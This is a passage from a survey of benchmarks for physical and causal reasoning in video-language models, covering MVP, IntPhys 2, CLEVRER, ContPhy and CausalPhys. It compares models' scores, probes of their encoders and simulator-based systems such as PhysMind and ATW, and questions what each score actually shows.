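Kim, Kim and Choi (2026), in *V-JEPA-LM*, split a model's answers to such a pair into a shared part and a differing part. Let *m* + *d* be the model's leaning towards "yes" on the first video and *m* − *d* its leaning on the second. Roughly speaking, *m* comes from the wording and from everything the two videos have in common, while *d* comes from the difference between them. If the right answers are "yes" and then "no", the model gets both right only if

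*d* > |*m*|.

Recognising the table and the ball increases only *m*. Guessing does not help much either. A model that says "yes" with probability *q*, whatever the video shows, gets a pair right with probability *q*(1 − *q*), which is at most 25%. A fixed preference for one answer gets every pair wrong here, though it can help on CausalVQA's paired questions.

The best freely downloadable model in 2025 scored 40.2% on MVP, compared with 92.9% for people and 25% for chance. If that model gave the same answer to both videos whenever it failed to detect the difference, it detected the difference in 40% of pairs and answered about 70% of the individual questions correctly, which would look respectable on another benchmark. If it instead picked an answer at random for each video, it detected the difference in only about 20% of pairs.

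Scores have risen since then, but slowly until recently. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) reported 44.5% for a VLM with eight billion parameters. In November 2026, Kim and colleagues measured 41.8% for Qwen3-VL-8B, 49.0% for PerceptionLM and 58.1% for their own model, V-JEPA-LM, in versions with four and eight billion parameters. Some of V-JEPA-LM's lead may come from its training data, which included about 66,000 questions on whether simulated events, such as an object vanishing, were possible. These are all fairly small models, and the largest commercial ones might do better.

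PerceptionLM also did unusually well on CausalVQA's causal questions, despite describing the videos poorly. Detecting small differences may matter more for causal questions than describing a scene does, although one model is weak evidence for that.

### Possible and impossible clips

Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025), in *IntPhys 2*, tested intuitive physics with 1,416 clips of around ten seconds, made with software for realistic video games. A model has to judge whether the events in a clip could happen. Each scene tests one of four principles:

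- permanence: objects continue to exist when they are out of sight;
- immutability: objects keep their shape and structure;
- continuity: objects move along unbroken paths;
- solidity: objects do not pass through one another.

Every scene has four clips. In one example, a silver ball rolls down a path that either has a brick on it or is clear, and the ball either carries on straight or changes course. A clip is possible if the ball carries on along a clear path or changes course when the brick is there, and impossible otherwise. The brick and the change of course therefore each appear equally often in possible and impossible clips, so a model that uses only one of them can score no better than 50%. To score higher, it has to detect both and account for how the ball's course depends on the brick.

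The decisive moment usually happens out of sight, behind an object or while the camera points elsewhere, so the task also requires remembering what was there before. The table gives accuracy in per cent for three VLMs, for the video encoder V-JEPA 2 and for people. The first three columns cover the main set of 1,012 clips, and the last covers 344 clips whose answers Meta keeps private.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Private set |
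|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.7 | 54.8 | 54.2 | 53.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 51.0 | 53.3 | 51.5 | 49.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.4 | 56.8 | 54.5 | 56.1 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 54.0 | 58.5 | 59.4 | 56.4 |
| People | 96.2 | 97.8 | 95.5 | 92.4 |

The models' scores on the main set are somewhat generous, because Bordes and colleagues ran most models about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best result in each column. They ran the private set only once. With 344 clips, chance alone could produce anything between about 45% and 55%, so Gemini and V-JEPA 2 were barely above chance. Taking a majority vote among three people also raises the human scores, but these details could not explain a difference of 36 points.

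With a fixed camera, Gemini scored 64.4% on permanence, 59.6% on immutability, 55.8% on solidity and 54.8% on continuity. People scored between 96% and 100% on all four. Bordes and colleagues tried up to 120 frames per clip, and most VLMs did worse as the number of frames rose, so missing the decisive moment between frames does not fully explain their failures. The wording of the prompt also had a large effect, as one would expect of models that are mostly guessing.

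V-JEPA 2 cannot answer questions by itself, so Bordes and colleagues measured its surprise, which is the error in its prediction of the next part of a video. An impossible event should produce a larger error than a possible one. By this measure, V-JEPA 2 scored 87% on the original IntPhys and an earlier V-JEPA model scored 98%, but both scored below 58% on the main set of IntPhys 2. *Critically Evaluating Physical Reasoning in Computational Models*, by Hu, Kanwisher and Pramod, gives a reason to doubt high scores on tests of surprise. An object that jumps from one place to another violates both the laws of physics and simple visual regularities, and a model may be reacting only to the visual violation.

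Newer systems have made little progress on IntPhys 2. Shang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PhiZero*, reported 56.3% for a system that generates video and picks the likelier of two matched clips. They presented this as the best score in their comparison, which left out V-JEPA 2's 57.5% on the same set.

Song and colleagues included IntPhys 2 in their audit of October 2026. A blind model scored 48.7%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 47.7% when it saw a single frame. Neither the wording nor any single image reveals the answer, so the benchmark works as its designers intended. With 32 frames, the audit reports 57.0% in one set of results and 64.3% in another. In a separate comparison of the same model with and without video, the video corrected 118 of 298 answers and made 103 correct answers wrong. It changed the answer to about three questions in four, but the net improvement is small enough to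 be chance.

Song and colleagues also had language models judge why the 32-frame answers were wrong. Their percentages correspond to 50 errors in spatial or physical understanding, 12 in reasoning or knowledge, and only 7 in perception. The perception count may be too low because the categories overlap. A model that fails to notice a ball passing through a brick has made both a perceptual and a physical mistake. The judges also saw the same 32 frames as the model and may have missed the same things.

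A low score on IntPhys 2 can therefore reflect more than poor perception. The model may have failed to detect the brick, failed to retain that information, or detected everything but failed to infer that the ball should have stopped or turned. Asking it whether there was a brick and whether the ball changed course would help separate these possibilities.

### Reading the encoder directly

One can also look for the missing information inside the model. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger network while keeping the larger network unchanged. If the probe learns to tell possible clips from impossible ones, the activations must contain something that distinguishes them. Punzo, Caselli and colleagues used this method in *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) to compare three ways of training a network on video without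 labels:

- V-JEPA models predict an abstract representation of hidden parts of the video.
- VideoMAE models fill in the pixels of hidden parts.
- LTX-Video removes noise from video step by step, in order to generate new clips.

A linear probe averages the activations over the whole clip and can then only add them up with fixed weights. An attentive probe receives the activations for different places and moments separately and can relate them to one another. Punzo and colleagues tested both at four depths in each network. The table gives the best result for each, in per cent.

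| Network | MVP, linear | MVP, attentive | IntPhys 2, linear | IntPhys 2, attentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 47.5 | 95.0 | 48.4 | 64.7 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 47.9 | 94.4 | 38.6 | 66.0 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 43.2 | 92.5 | 36.6 | 58.8 |
| VideoMAE | 35.8 | 91.9 | 31.4 | 73.9 |
| VideoMAE-v2 | 36.0 | 89.9 | 51.0 | 58.8 |
| LTX-Video | 50.2 | 83.0 | 49.7 | 48.4 |

The MVP figures are the share of pairs for which a model answers correctly on both videos, and chance is 25%. For IntPhys 2, a scene counts as correct only if the probe rates both possible clips as more plausible than both impossible ones. There are six ways to pick two clips out of four, so chance is about 17%.

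The networks clearly hold the information in some form, and on Minimal Video Pairs (MVP) it depends heavily on relating moments to one another. With the attentive probe, LTX-Video was the weakest on both tests. Neither V-JEPA nor VideoMAE was consistently better than the other. When Punzo and colleagues compared versions of equal size, V-JEPA was significantly ahead on MVP but not on IntPhys 2. The IntPhys 2 results come from only 51 test scenes, so VideoMAE's 73.9% has a margin of error of about 12 points. The networks were also trained on different videos, so the differences in their scores cannot be attributed to training method alone.

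V-JEPA 2's 94.4% and the 44.5% of the VLM that uses it are not comparable, so the gap does not show that the VLM loses half of the information in its encoder. Punzo and colleagues used only the 4,943 pairs that ask whether an event was physically plausible, less than a fifth of MVP. They trained their probes on 2,965 of these pairs and tested them on others from the same sources, with the same types of question. A probe could therefore learn what impossible clips look like in these particular simulations, while the VLM was tested on all kinds of question. Punzo and colleagues also point out that a successful probe does not show that a model uses the information.

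Kim and colleagues provide the cleaner comparison, because they put the same 540 questions to a probe and to a VLM. Each video shows two copies of a clip, and the question is whether one plays faster than the other, slower, or at the same speed, so chance is 33.3%. A linear probe on the frozen V-JEPA encoder got 86.7% right. After the layers that convert the encoder's output into tokens, a probe still got 83.5%. Inside the language model, probe accuracy fell to around 50%, and the VLM itself answered 33.7% of the questions correctly. When Kim and colleagues changed the speed of a clip, the VLM gave the same answer in 89% of cases.

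They then added training questions that the model could answer only by attending to a change, such as whether a clip ran forwards or backwards. These made up about 6% of the training examples. With the same encoder, the VLM now answered 92.8% of the speed questions correctly. It had failed earlier because captions and ordinary questions had done little to train the language model to use the motion that the encoder already recorded.

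Results differed with SigLIP, an encoder that processes each frame separately and was trained to match images with text. A probe on SigLIP answered only 36.4% of the speed questions correctly. The additional training brought the VLM's accuracy to no more than 34.8% at the same stage, though it reached 55.7% by the end of training. Many freely downloadable VLMs use similar encoders. A model that misses a movement may therefore lack the information in a usable form, or may have it and fail to use it, and its answer alone doesn't show which.

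### From a missed detail to a wrong cause

Even modest perception errors can produce a noticeable gap in causal answers. On CausalVQA, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84.2% of single descriptive questions correctly, and people answered 90.6%. Suppose a predictive question depends on two separate facts of this kind, and both the model and people reason perfectly once they have both facts. Gemini would then get 0.842², or about 71%, and people 0.906², or about 82%. The gap would grow from 6 points to 11 with no difference in reasoning.

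The actual difference on predictive questions was 26 points. On these assumptions, perception errors would explain less than half of it, unless the facts that decide a predictive question are harder to see than those in the descriptive questions. MVP suggests that they may well be. It is difficult to say how much harder, because Krojer and colleagues chose videos that each have a nearly identical counterpart, and most questions about a video do not depend on such a fine distinction.

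Better perception may not be enough to answer causal questions, however. The four-billion-parameter V-JEPA-LM beat the larger PerceptionLM by 9 points on MVP but scored 6 points lower on NExT-QA, which has many why-questions (79.3% against 85.7%). This comparison gives no evidence that perceiving motion better leads to better explanations, though NExT-QA is a poor test of the connection because models can guess many of its answers without the video.

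A model can answer causal questions correctly without seeing well, if things happen in the usual way. Song and colleagues describe a video that runs backwards, from a butterfly beside its chrysalis to the chrysalis alone. All nine freely downloadable models they tested answered that the insect was turning into a butterfly. Claude Opus 5 gave the same answer when it received a fixed set of frames, but answered correctly when it could use tools to examine the video. If the video had run forwards, the models' expectation would have given the right answer, and nobody would have noticed that they had not followed the order of events.

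Neither benchmark requires a model to explain an event or reason about an alternative to it. Judging all four clips of the silver ball correctly requires knowledge of how the ball moves with and without the brick, which a counterfactual question would also require. But the benchmark shows the model each case, and the model only has to judge whether it looks right. It doesn't have to work out from the clip with the brick where the ball would have gone if the path had been clear, or identify the brick as the reason the ball turned.

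## CLEVRER again in 2026: general models and simulators built from video

The systems that did well on CLEVRER between 2019 and 2021 had all trained on its videos and questions. In 2026, researchers at Tsinghua University tested general VLMs on the same kinds of questions without training them for the test. They compared these VLMs with two systems of their own, PhysMind and Asking the World (ATW), which turn each video into an executable world, a simulation that a program can continue or alter to answer a question.

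*Asking the World* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,000 of CLEVRER's validation videos, with 4,280 questions. The table gives per-question accuracy followed by per-option accuracy, in per cent. Sampling error is about two to four points either way. The figures for the general models also appear in *PhysMind*, an earlier paper by the same group, so the two papers report the same measurements of those models.

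| Model | Explanatory | Predictive | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 7.2 / 49.3 | 25.4 / 49.7 | 9.8 / 50.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (blind) | 27.0 / 64.6 | 24.7 / 48.9 | 10.1 / 50.1 |
| GPT-4o | 36.8 / 70.5 | 35.6 / 55.0 | 15.6 / 56.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.3 / 74.7 | 42.7 / 53.5 | 16.6 / 58.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.9 / 79.2 | 61.8 / 71.3 | 25.4 / 63.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.2 / 89.6 | 85.7 / 90.7 | 51.3 / 76.7 |
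| PhysMind | 77.0 / 87.4 | 67.0 / 82.3 | 70.6 / 88.1 |
| ATW | 83.9 / 92.3 | 88.6 / 91.4 | 75.2 / 90.3 |

### What closed and what did not

From GPT-4o to GPT-5.5, per-question accuracy rose by 40 points on explanatory questions, 50 on predictive ones and 36 on counterfactual ones. GPT-4o judged 55% of predictive options correctly, hardly better than guessing, while GPT-5.5 judged 91% correctly. GPT-5.5's per-question score on predictive questions, 85.7%, is within two points of what Aloe reached after training on thousands of CLEVRER's videos.

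Counterfactual questions are still the weakest type for all four general models. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 25.4% per question and 63.5% per option, almost the same as MAC (V+), the best 2019 baseline on these questions, which had been trained on the benchmark. Gemini did far better on explanatory questions, scoring 60.9% against 22.3% for MAC (V+).

GPT-5.5 scored 26 points lower on counterfactual questions than on explanatory ones. The scoring rule does not cause this gap, because both types have between three and four options on average. Much of it may come from the wording of the questions. Without the video, Gemini 3 Flash got 27.0% of explanatory questions right but only 10.1% of counterfactual ones, which is the same as guessing. Subtracting these scores from GPT-5.5's leaves 50 points for explanatory questions and 41 for counterfactual ones, a gap of 9 points. The same subtraction leaves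 a gap of 19 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Testing each model without the video would give a better correction than using Gemini 3 Flash's scores for both.

### Limits of the comparison

Neither paper used CLEVRER's descriptive questions, so the scores can show only how the three causal types compare with one another, not whether these models answer descriptive questions better than causal ones.

The GPT models got eight frames from each five-second clip, while the Gemini models got the video itself. Google's default is one frame per second, or about five frames per clip, so the Gemini models may have seen less of the motion than the GPT models did. With so few frames, both groups of models had to infer most collisions from how the objects moved before and after them. The difference in input may explain some of the gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5.

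CLEVRER's validation videos and their answers have also been public for years, so a general model's training data may include them. Nobody outside the companies can easily check this. If GPT-5.5 was trained on CLEVRER's questions, its scores would be weaker evidence of how it handles an unfamiliar kind of scene.

Neither paper tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, which are newer than GPT-5.5. *DominoBench* (2026) did, but it tests multi-step physical reasoning from still images rather than video. In one of its conditions, Fable 5.2 got 50% of 38 items exactly right, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each got 53%, and Claude Opus 4.1, from 2025, got 42%. With only 38 items, the margin of error is about 16 points, which is too large to show how much the newer models have improved.

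### Could GPT-5.5 be answering as if nothing had been removed?

GPT-5.5 scored 51.3% on counterfactual questions, about 20 points below the 71% that Ding, Hill and colleagues estimated a model would score from an accurate description of the video alone.

GPT-5.5 does not perceive every collision, so a fairer comparison has to allow for its mistakes about the video. One rough way is to use its explanatory score as a measure of how often it gets all the relevant events right. If it did so on 77% of counterfactual questions as well, and then answered as if the question were descriptive, it would score about

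0.77 × 0.71 ≈ 0.55.

That is close to GPT-5.5's actual score of 51.3%, although this is an inference from two separate studies, and neither reports it. The score is therefore not evidence that the model reasons about what would have happened otherwise. It also doesn't show that the model ignores the removal, because a model that took the removal into account but misjudged the resulting motion could score the same. A better test would use only the 29% of questions on which reporting what happened in the video always fails, but neither paper gives scores for these.

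Training small models on CLEVRER raises the same doubt about where a score comes from. *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?* (2026) reports on four small models trained by reinforcement learning with rewards for answers that a program can check. On 105 counterfactual questions with one right option, a four-billion-parameter model gained 19 points with the video and 20 without it, so the whole improvement may have come from the wording or the answer format. Gemma gained 23 points with the video and only 6 without it, so the video probably mattered for that model.

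In *Does the Model Use What It Cites?*, Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy (2026) tested more directly whether small models use the video. They trained models with two to three billion parameters to name the part of the picture that each step of their reasoning was based on, then blacked out those parts. On CLEVRER, this turned 9.7% of the correct answers into wrong ones, compared with 4.5% when they blacked out areas of the same size elsewhere. The answers therefore depended to some extent on the named parts. About nine in ten correct answers survived the blackout, but the models may still have used the objects in those parts, since an object is usually visible in other frames too.

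### How PhysMind and ATW build a simulation

*PhysMind* builds one simulation per video before it receives any question. Gemini 3 Flash directs the work, and specialised programs do most of the measuring:

1. SAM 3, a network that finds and follows objects, outlines every visible object in every frame. Gemini then labels each one with its colour, material and shape.
2. Other networks estimate the camera's properties and the distance to each point in the picture, then reconstruct each object in three dimensions.
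3. A tracking program follows each object's position and orientation forwards and backwards through the video. PhysMind corrects the tracks so that, for example, objects sliding on one surface stay on it.
4. An optimiser fits the starting velocities, the friction, the ratios between the objects' masses and their bounciness. It adjusts these values until the simulated tracks match the observed ones.
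5. Once a question arrives, Gemini chooses an operation. It can inspect the simulation, continue it past the end of the video, or remove an object and run it again. It answers from the resulting list of collisions.

PhysMind does not advance its simulation in small time steps. Between collisions, it calculates an object's position directly from a formula. An object sliding at speed *v* on a surface with friction coefficient *μ* slows down steadily and stops after a distance of

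*v*²/(2*μg*),

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. When two objects collide head-on, PhysMind calculates the impulse *J*, which is the amount of momentum that passes from one to the other:

*J* = (1 + *e*)*u* / (1/*m*₁ + 1/*m*₂).

Here *u* is the speed at which the objects approach each other, and *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses. The bounciness *e* ranges from 0, when the objects do not bounce, to 1, when they separate as fast as they approached. The first object loses *J*/*m*₁ of speed and the second gains *J*/*m*₂.

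ATW follows a similar plan but fixes less of it in advance. It reads the questions before it builds anything and models only what they require. It also chooses whether to simulate each object as a rigid body, soft body, cloth, rope or fluid. In one example, it first treated an object as rigid, then switched to a soft body after detecting that the object changed shape in the video.

ATW fits the physical values with the cross-entropy method. It tries many random combinations, keeps those whose simulated motion is closest to the video, draws new combinations from around the best ones, and repeats. The basic simulation then stays fixed, and ATW answers the questions by running altered copies of it.

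### One removal question

Suppose a red sphere slides at 2 metres per second into a blue cylinder at rest. The cylinder has twice the sphere's mass, and the bounciness is 0.5. Since only the ratio of the masses matters, they can be written as 1 and 2, which gives

*J* = 1.5 × 2 / (1 + 0.5) = 2.

The sphere loses 2/1 = 2 metres per second and stops. The cylinder gains 2/2 = 1 metre per second. With a friction coefficient of 0.1, it can slide about 0.51 metres, so it hits a yellow cube 0.4 metres away. Later a green sphere rolls across the place where the cylinder stood.

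To build the simulation, the system has to estimate these physical values from the motion in the video. If it estimated that the cylinder was three times as heavy as the sphere, the simulated cylinder would leave the collision at 0.75 metres per second and stop after 0.29 metres, short of the cube. In the video, the cylinder reaches the cube, so the optimiser would have to change the estimate.

A counterfactual question might be whether, without the red sphere, the cylinder would hit the cube or the green sphere would hit the cylinder. PhysMind deletes the red sphere from its first frame, keeps the fitted values of the other objects, and recalculates the motion from the beginning. Nothing pushes the cylinder, so it stays where it was and never reaches the cube. The green sphere arrives at the same place as before and hits the cylinder, which is still there.

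A model that reported the collisions in the video would get both options wrong. So would a model that crossed out every collision that followed from the red sphere, because the collision between the green sphere and the cylinder never happens in the video. To answer questions like this one, a model has to work out how the objects would move in the altered scene. In one of the real examples in *PhysMind*, which asks what will happen without a cylinder, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each chose one right option and one wrong one, while PhysMind chose both right ones after simulating the altered scene.

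### What each part contributes

Both systems use Gemini 3 Flash, which on its own got 16.6% of the counterfactual questions right. PhysMind raised this to 70.6% and ATW to 75.2%. Zeng and colleagues used 100 of the videos to test where the improvement comes from. When they gave Gemini 3 Flash ATW's object tracks and geometry but no simulation, it got 9.7% right, the same as guessing. When they let it build and run a simulation once, without revising it, it got 70.8%.

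PhysMind's results show the same contrast. When it had the tracks but could not run the simulation, its counterfactual score on 100 videos fell from 71.9% to 16.2%, while its predictive score rose slightly, from 60.0% to 61.4%.

The simulation also gives Gemini 3 Flash a complete list of collisions, with their times and the objects involved, so these results are weaker evidence than they seem that the model could not simulate and that its perception mattered little. Object tracks are long series of positions from which the model has to work out the collisions itself. If the 71% estimate is right, an accurate list of the collisions in the original video could by itself produce almost exactly the 70.8% that the single simulation achieved. To tell whether the list or the rerun helped, researchers would have to give the model the list of collisions in the unaltered video without a rerun. Neither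 paper includes that comparison.

Fitting the physical values accurately mattered a great deal for some questions and not at all for others. The next table shows ATW's per-question accuracy (%) on the 100 videos when Zeng and colleagues changed how it found those values. The error column gives the median difference between simulated and observed tracks.

| Fitting method | Error | Explanatory | Predictive | Counterfactual |
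|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (default values) | 29.2 cm | 25.6 | 97.1 | 1.1 |
| Random search | 3.5 cm | 41.7 | 91.4 | 27.0 |
| Cross-entropy method | 0.8 cm | 86.1 | 94.3 | 75.1 |

ATW answered predictive questions just as well when its physical values had not been fitted to the video. It probably continues the tracked motion from the end of the clip, and a wrong value for friction or mass makes little difference over two seconds. For a counterfactual question it replays the scene from the start, so errors accumulate, as they did in NS-DR. The drop in accuracy on explanatory questions is more surprising, because the events they ask about are all visible in the video. ATW apparently takes those events from its simulation too, so it gets them wrong when the simulation is bad.

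PhysMind's predictive score may be low because it often accepts both options or rejects both, which is never correct. By the same calculation as for MAC (V), it did so on about 31% of predictive questions, compared with 10% for GPT-5.5. PhysMind's instructions include the possibility that none of the options is right. By default, it also runs the simulation for only 20% longer than the video. That covers one of the two seconds that CLEVRER withheld, so PhysMind could miss a later collision and reject both options. If each model had to choose one option, the expected score would be 82% for PhysMind and 91% for GPT-5.5.

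The explanatory scores have a different weakness, which is that PhysMind's instructions include rules written for CLEVRER. For example, a collision cannot be responsible for an earlier one, and two collisions that share an object are evidence of a causal chain. These rules are close to the benchmark's own definition of responsibility, which raises an objection similar to the one against NS-DR, that it had the rules built in. Even with this help, PhysMind only matched GPT-5.5 on explanatory questions.

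PhysMind made 117 errors on the 100 videos, and 92% of them arose while it was building the simulation, for example when it merged two objects or placed a collision at the wrong time. Few were wrong answers based on a good simulation. When Zeng and colleagues replaced Gemini 3 Flash with Qwen3-VL, ATW's overall score fell only from 82.3% to 76.3%, so most of the physical reasoning evidently happens outside the VLM.

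### Cloth, ropes and fluids

*ContPhy* (2024) is a benchmark about materials that bend or flow. It has four types of question, which cover properties such as density, future events, counterfactual changes, and which change would achieve a given goal. Zeng and colleagues used 600 of its videos with 1,950 questions. Scores are percentages.

| Model | Property | Predictive | Counterfactual | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
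| Random guessing | 40.5 | 31.5 | 12.9 | 13.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (blind) | 47.5 | 41.3 | 23.2 | 29.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60.0 | 43.9 | 23.2 | 22.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.5 | 50.8 | 69.5 | 69.1 |
| ATW | 81.7 | 62.2 | 63.0 | 67.2 |

GPT-5.5 beat ATW by 6.5 points on the counterfactual questions without using a simulator. The sampling error on that difference is about 6 points, so the lead may be small, but a model that could not reason about changes is unlikely to have come close. GPT-5.5 also scored 19 points higher on counterfactual questions than on predictive ones, whereas on CLEVRER it did better on the predictive ones. Its low counterfactual score on CLEVRER is therefore unlikely to reflect a general inability to answer such questions. However, there is no score for GPT-5.5 without the video, so it is unclear how much of its success came from the video. Gemini 3 Flash answered the counterfactual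 questions no better with the video than without it.

Better fitting did not help consistently on ContPhy either. On 41 goal questions, ATW scored 80.5% with default values and 65.9% after fitting. With so few questions, much of that difference could be chance, but there is no sign of the large gains that fitting brought on CLEVRER.

*Integrating Simulation and Chain-of-thought Reasoning in Multimodal-Language Models For Physical Reasoning* (Wang, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) used a different kind of simulator, a network that generates video. For a counterfactual question, an image generator edits a frame to include the change, and the video generator then shows what follows. On counterfactual questions about fluids, Gemini 3 Pro scored 10 points higher with these simulations than when it reasoned in words. On questions about the properties of bouncing balls, reasoning in words scored 27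 points higher than simulation. Results for predictive questions were mixed. In this study too, simulation was most useful when the video did not already contain the answer.

### Hidden properties and real videos

In *Physion++* (2023), Tung, Ding and colleagues built videos whose outcome depends on a property that is not directly visible, such as mass, friction or bounciness. The opening shows the objects moving, which gives clues to the property. In many videos, a curtain then hides the scene while the objects change places. The question is whether a red object will hit a yellow one after the video ends.

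PhysMind scored 59.6% on 384 of these videos, while GPT-5.5 scored 58.1% and Gemini 3 Flash 51.6%. All three are near the chance level of 50%, and the difference between PhysMind and GPT-5.5 is only six videos. Simulation has a far smaller advantage here than on CLEVRER, even though mass, friction and bounciness are the properties PhysMind fits.

The videos come in pairs that look alike when the prediction begins but differ in the hidden property and end in opposite ways. PhysMind got both videos right in 52 of the 192 pairs, one right in 125 and neither in 15. Getting only one right means giving the same answer to both, so PhysMind did not tell the two videos apart in about two thirds of the pairs. When it gave different answers, it was right in 52 of 67 pairs, clearly better than guessing. GPT-5.5 was right in 43 of the 55 pairs where its answers differed, almost the same rate. Both systems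 therefore picked up the hidden property in some videos but missed it in most.

Zeng and colleagues also filmed 60 videos, with one question each. ATW answered 71.7% correctly, GPT-5.5 43.3% and Gemini 3 Flash 33.3%. On 20 counterfactual questions about billiards, such as what would happen without one of the balls, ATW got 17 right and GPT-5.5 got seven. ATW's lead over GPT-5.5 was smaller on the predictive questions, at 14 to nine for bouncing balls and 12 to ten for toy cars. The bouncing-ball questions had yes or no answers, so even ATW's 14 out of 20 could be luck.

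Human observers supplied the answers to the billiards questions, because nobody can film what would have happened without a particular ball. Zeng and colleagues kept only questions that the observers could answer with high confidence, which probably favours simpler collisions. The test suggests that a simulator can help with real objects on a table, but it is too small and too similar to CLEVRER's scenes to provide much evidence about ordinary video.

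### A missing simulator or poor measurements

A simulator can help a model by working out the consequences of a change when the model can't, or because building the simulation forces the model to measure the scene carefully. Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a case in *The Flip Test* where only the measurement mattered. They used pairs of nearly identical pictures with opposite outcomes, such as a box resting just before or just past the point where it would fall off a table.

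Gemini 4 Argon, a newer model than those tested on CLEVRER, got both outcomes right in 87.3% of the pairs based on real scenes. When it could write programs to measure the picture, the score rose to 93.3%. On 480 simulated pictures that varied the distance from the tipping point in small steps, measuring raised its accuracy from 74.2% to over 99%. Running a physics engine on the measurements changed fewer than 1% of the answers.

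The outcomes in these pictures depend on one or two quantities, so a program that has measured how far the box hangs over the edge can get the answer from a simple rule. No such rule exists for a chain of collisions in which each one sets the direction of the next, and on CLEVRER the tracks alone did not help Gemini 3 Flash answer counterfactual questions. The two results are compatible if simulation matters mainly when a change has consequences several steps later. But the models also differ. Gemini 4 Argon could choose what to measure and calculate with the results, whereas Gemini 3 Flash received tracks it had no way to process. A newer model might be able to answer correctly from the same tracks by writing its own simulation.

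*PhysCodeGym* (2026) tests roughly that ability. A coding agent watches an eight-second video and has to write code that reproduces it in Blender, a 3D animation program. The motion must come from forces, constraints and starting conditions, so the agent cannot copy the objects' paths from the video.

Models with access to a simulator don't always use it well. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) reports that many agents seldom used an available simulator, and that larger or more capable agents were less likely to use it. When agents did use it, they sometimes overrode its results with their own reasoning or failed to examine the alternatives. PhysMind avoids part of this problem because it instructs the model to remove the object and rerun the scene for a counterfactual question. Its high scores therefore show that Gemini 3 Flash can follow this procedure,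 but not that it would do so without being told.

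## CausalPhys and CaST-Bench: checking the reasoning as well as the answer (2026)

The benchmarks CausalPhys and CaST-Bench, both from 2026, score a model's explanation as well as its answer. PhysMind works from a simulation that a reader can inspect, but a VLM that answers directly gives at most a written explanation, which may be wrong when the answer is right, or the reverse. In one CausalPhys question, a hand reaches into a refrigerator, and the model has to say how many shelves the hand must move to take out a pot. GPT-4o wrote that one upward movement was enough but chose the option for two.

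### A causal graph for every question

Tang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Scaffolding for Physical Reasoning*, built CausalPhys from photographs and short clips in 11 public collections. Its 3,062 multiple-choice questions fall into four domains:

- Perception (951 questions) covers what is in the scene, including facts that take some working out, such as where a computer monitor seen in a mirror really stands.
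- Anticipation (900) covers what will happen next, such as whether a car will collide.
- Intervention (573) covers the effect of a change, such as whether a defender would block the ball if he could jump a metre higher.
- Goal orientation (638) covers which action would achieve a given aim.

Ten graduate students in science and engineering wrote the questions and drew a causal graph for each one. The nodes are objects, their attributes, and events. An arrow from one node to another means that the first directly causes the second, although Tang and colleagues also use arrows to connect objects with their attributes.

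One question shows a toy digger and asks which tool would take it apart. Its graph has four nodes: the screw, the screw type (described as "cross shape"), the tool, and the disassembly of the toy. Suppose the arrows run in that order, from the screw to its type, from the type to the tool, and from the tool to the disassembly. A language model acting as judge then answers a list of yes/no questions about the VLM's explanation. It checks whether the explanation mentions each node, describes the screw type as cross-shaped, and states each of the three causal links. The score for links, which Tang and colleagues call relation awareness, is

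links stated in the explanation / links in the graph.

GPT-4o wrote that the visible screws had cross-shaped heads and therefore needed a Phillips screwdriver. It would get full marks for nodes and probably two of the three links, since hardly anyone would write that a screw causes the shape of its own head. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the same tool, but mainly because toys of this kind usually have Phillips screws. Its explanation would score about the same, because the judge reads only the text and cannot distinguish an observation from an assumption. (The printed answer key gives a different tool, presumably by mistake.)

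The link scores are low for all the models, and Tang and colleagues conclude that models recognise objects but fail to connect them. Part of the difference between node and link scores comes from the metric, because stating a link requires mentioning both of its nodes. GPT-4o mentioned 68% of the nodes. If it mentioned each node independently, both ends of a link would appear in only 0.68², or about 46%, of cases. It stated 28% of the links. The instructions also ask for a "one-sentence rationale" in one place and up to eight sentences in another, and a model that writes one sentence will leave out most links. Without a score for explanations written by people, it is hard to say how far 28% falls below a good explanation.

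The judge seems fairly reliable at this narrow task. On 320 samples, GPT-5.4 agreed with a trained human at a kappa of 0.82, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. However, the benchmark's main scores came from GPT-4o, an older model.

### Perception is not clearly easier

The table gives accuracy and then the share of causal links stated, both in per cent, for four of the eleven models Tang and colleagues tested.

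| Model | Perception | Anticipation | Intervention | Goal orientation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-78B | 62.6 / 39.8 | 58.0 / 23.4 | 57.1 / 28.6 | 58.0 / 28.6 |
| GPT-4o | 58.9 / 34.1 | 60.1 / 23.5 | 57.1 / 27.6 | 58.8 / 23.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.2 / 30.9 | 58.2 / 20.6 | 55.7 / 24.6 | 54.4 / 19.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.7 / 34.9 | 53.2 / 22.4 | 56.7 / 30.8 | 47.0 / 22.4 |

These figures do not show a steep decline between domains, although Tang and colleagues write that performance "precipitously declines" when a question requires understanding physical relations. GPT-4o scored 58.9% both on perception and on the other three domains combined. From perception to the other domains, scores dropped by 3 points for Gemini, 5 for InternVL3 and 6 for Claude. The drop was larger for some weaker models, reaching 14 points for Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

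This is not evidence against a descriptive-causal gap either, because many perception questions are not simply descriptive. Most models scored below 40% on questions about mirrors and reflections, which make up a quarter of the perception domain. Chance accuracy may also differ between domains, because the number of options varies and some questions are yes-or-no. Tang and colleagues do not report chance or human accuracy by domain.

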